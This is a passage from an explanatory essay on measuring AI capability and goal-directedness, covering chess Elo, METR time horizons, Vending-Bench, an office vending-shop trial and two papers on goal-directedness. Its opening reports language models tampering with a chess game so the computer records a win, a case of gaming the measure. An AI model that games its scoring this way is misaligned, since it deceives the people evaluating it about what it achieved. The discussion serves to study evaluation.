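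The number of bits a model scores for tampering depends on how the goal is defined. If the goal is for the computer to record a win, a model that tampers scores the same as one that plays brilliantly, up to 196 bits against a baseline of random moves. If the goal is to win by legal play, it scores nothing. The researchers told the models to win, which leaves some doubt about whether the models misunderstood the task or ignored what the researchers obviously meant. Either way, the recorded result is no longer evidence of chess strength.

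These models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and had almost no chance of succeeding honestly, so we can't infer from the finding how often current systems would do the same. It does show that a system can play a game badly and still find a way to bypass it. A weaker chess player may therefore get a better result than a stronger one, which their ratings would not predict.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Write $t$ for the time a task takes a person. METR fits a curve of the form

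$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon at 50% success and $\beta$ is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula in another form, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of its length as the opponent's rating. The important difference is that hours of human work, unlike Elo points, have a meaning outside the test.

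In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released nine months earlier. In May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long.

A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete half of the 16-hour tasks, which doesn't mean that it can work reliably for two days. With $\beta$ at 0.7, roughly what METR's first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply, it would complete 80% of the four-hour tasks and 94% of the one-hour ones. Nor does the horizon mean that the model could replace a worker for 16 hours, since the worker would also know the company, its code and its customers.

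METR's tasks involve far more kinds of action than chess, and a model has to work out its own approach to them. But each task still has a fixed starting point, a scoring program and no rivals, and METR can run it again. A scoring program can miss part of what the customer wants. In 2025, METR's researchers gave 18 real jobs from open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation. Later models may do much better.

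### Simulated and real shops

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, is close to the shop example. A language model runs a simulated vending machine. It begins with $500, pays a daily fee, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is the value of its cash and goods at the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, averaged about $2,218, while the one person who tried it made $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Some runs failed because a model misread a delivery date, assumed its goods had arrived and never recovered. A game rating would hardly reveal this weakness, since a chess player gets a correct view of the board at every turn. The test also measures whether a model can stay on task through thousands of small, easy decisions.

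The simulation has most of the features of a game that a real shop lacks: a single score in dollars, customers who follow a formula, and as many restarts as the researchers' budget allows. Giving every model the same starting money also controls for wealth, and repeating the runs controls for luck.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It lost money. It bought metal cubes because staff asked for them and sold them at a loss, gave discounts to people who argued for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. The real customers bargained and made jokes, which a demand formula doesn't do. In a second trial later that year, with newer models and better tools, the losses mostly stopped, though staff could still talk the shopkeeper into bad deals. The simulation and the office used different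 models, so comparing them can't show exactly how much of the difficulty came from the open environment, as running one model in both would.

### Does the system use what it can do?

A poor result can come from a lack of ability or from a failure to apply it. Bot B, the program that keeps offering draws, fails for the second reason, and no one could tell this from its rating alone.

Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building a tower of the right height when each measurement of a block was slightly wrong. They tested skills such as measuring, planning and carrying out a plan separately, then worked out how well a model should do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. The gap between that figure and the model's actual performance measures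 how far it falls short of full effort towards the goal. Most models fell short, often by taking too few measurements. Telling them to try harder helped only a little.

The same method could help with the shop. An owner who counts stock accurately and bargains well in separate tests, but makes little money, may not be applying those skills to the business, or may not want the money very much. We can't tell which from the test, because it is based on the assumption that she has the goal.

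Matt MacDermott and colleagues start from behaviour instead in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a goal than by assuming it chooses at random. This turns Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal should help predict events into a quantity that researchers can calculate. Researchers don't have to assign the system a goal, but they still have to supply a list of possible goals and a model of the available choices. A business owner who closes on Mondays to look after her father could seem to have no consistent aim if the list contained only kinds of profit.
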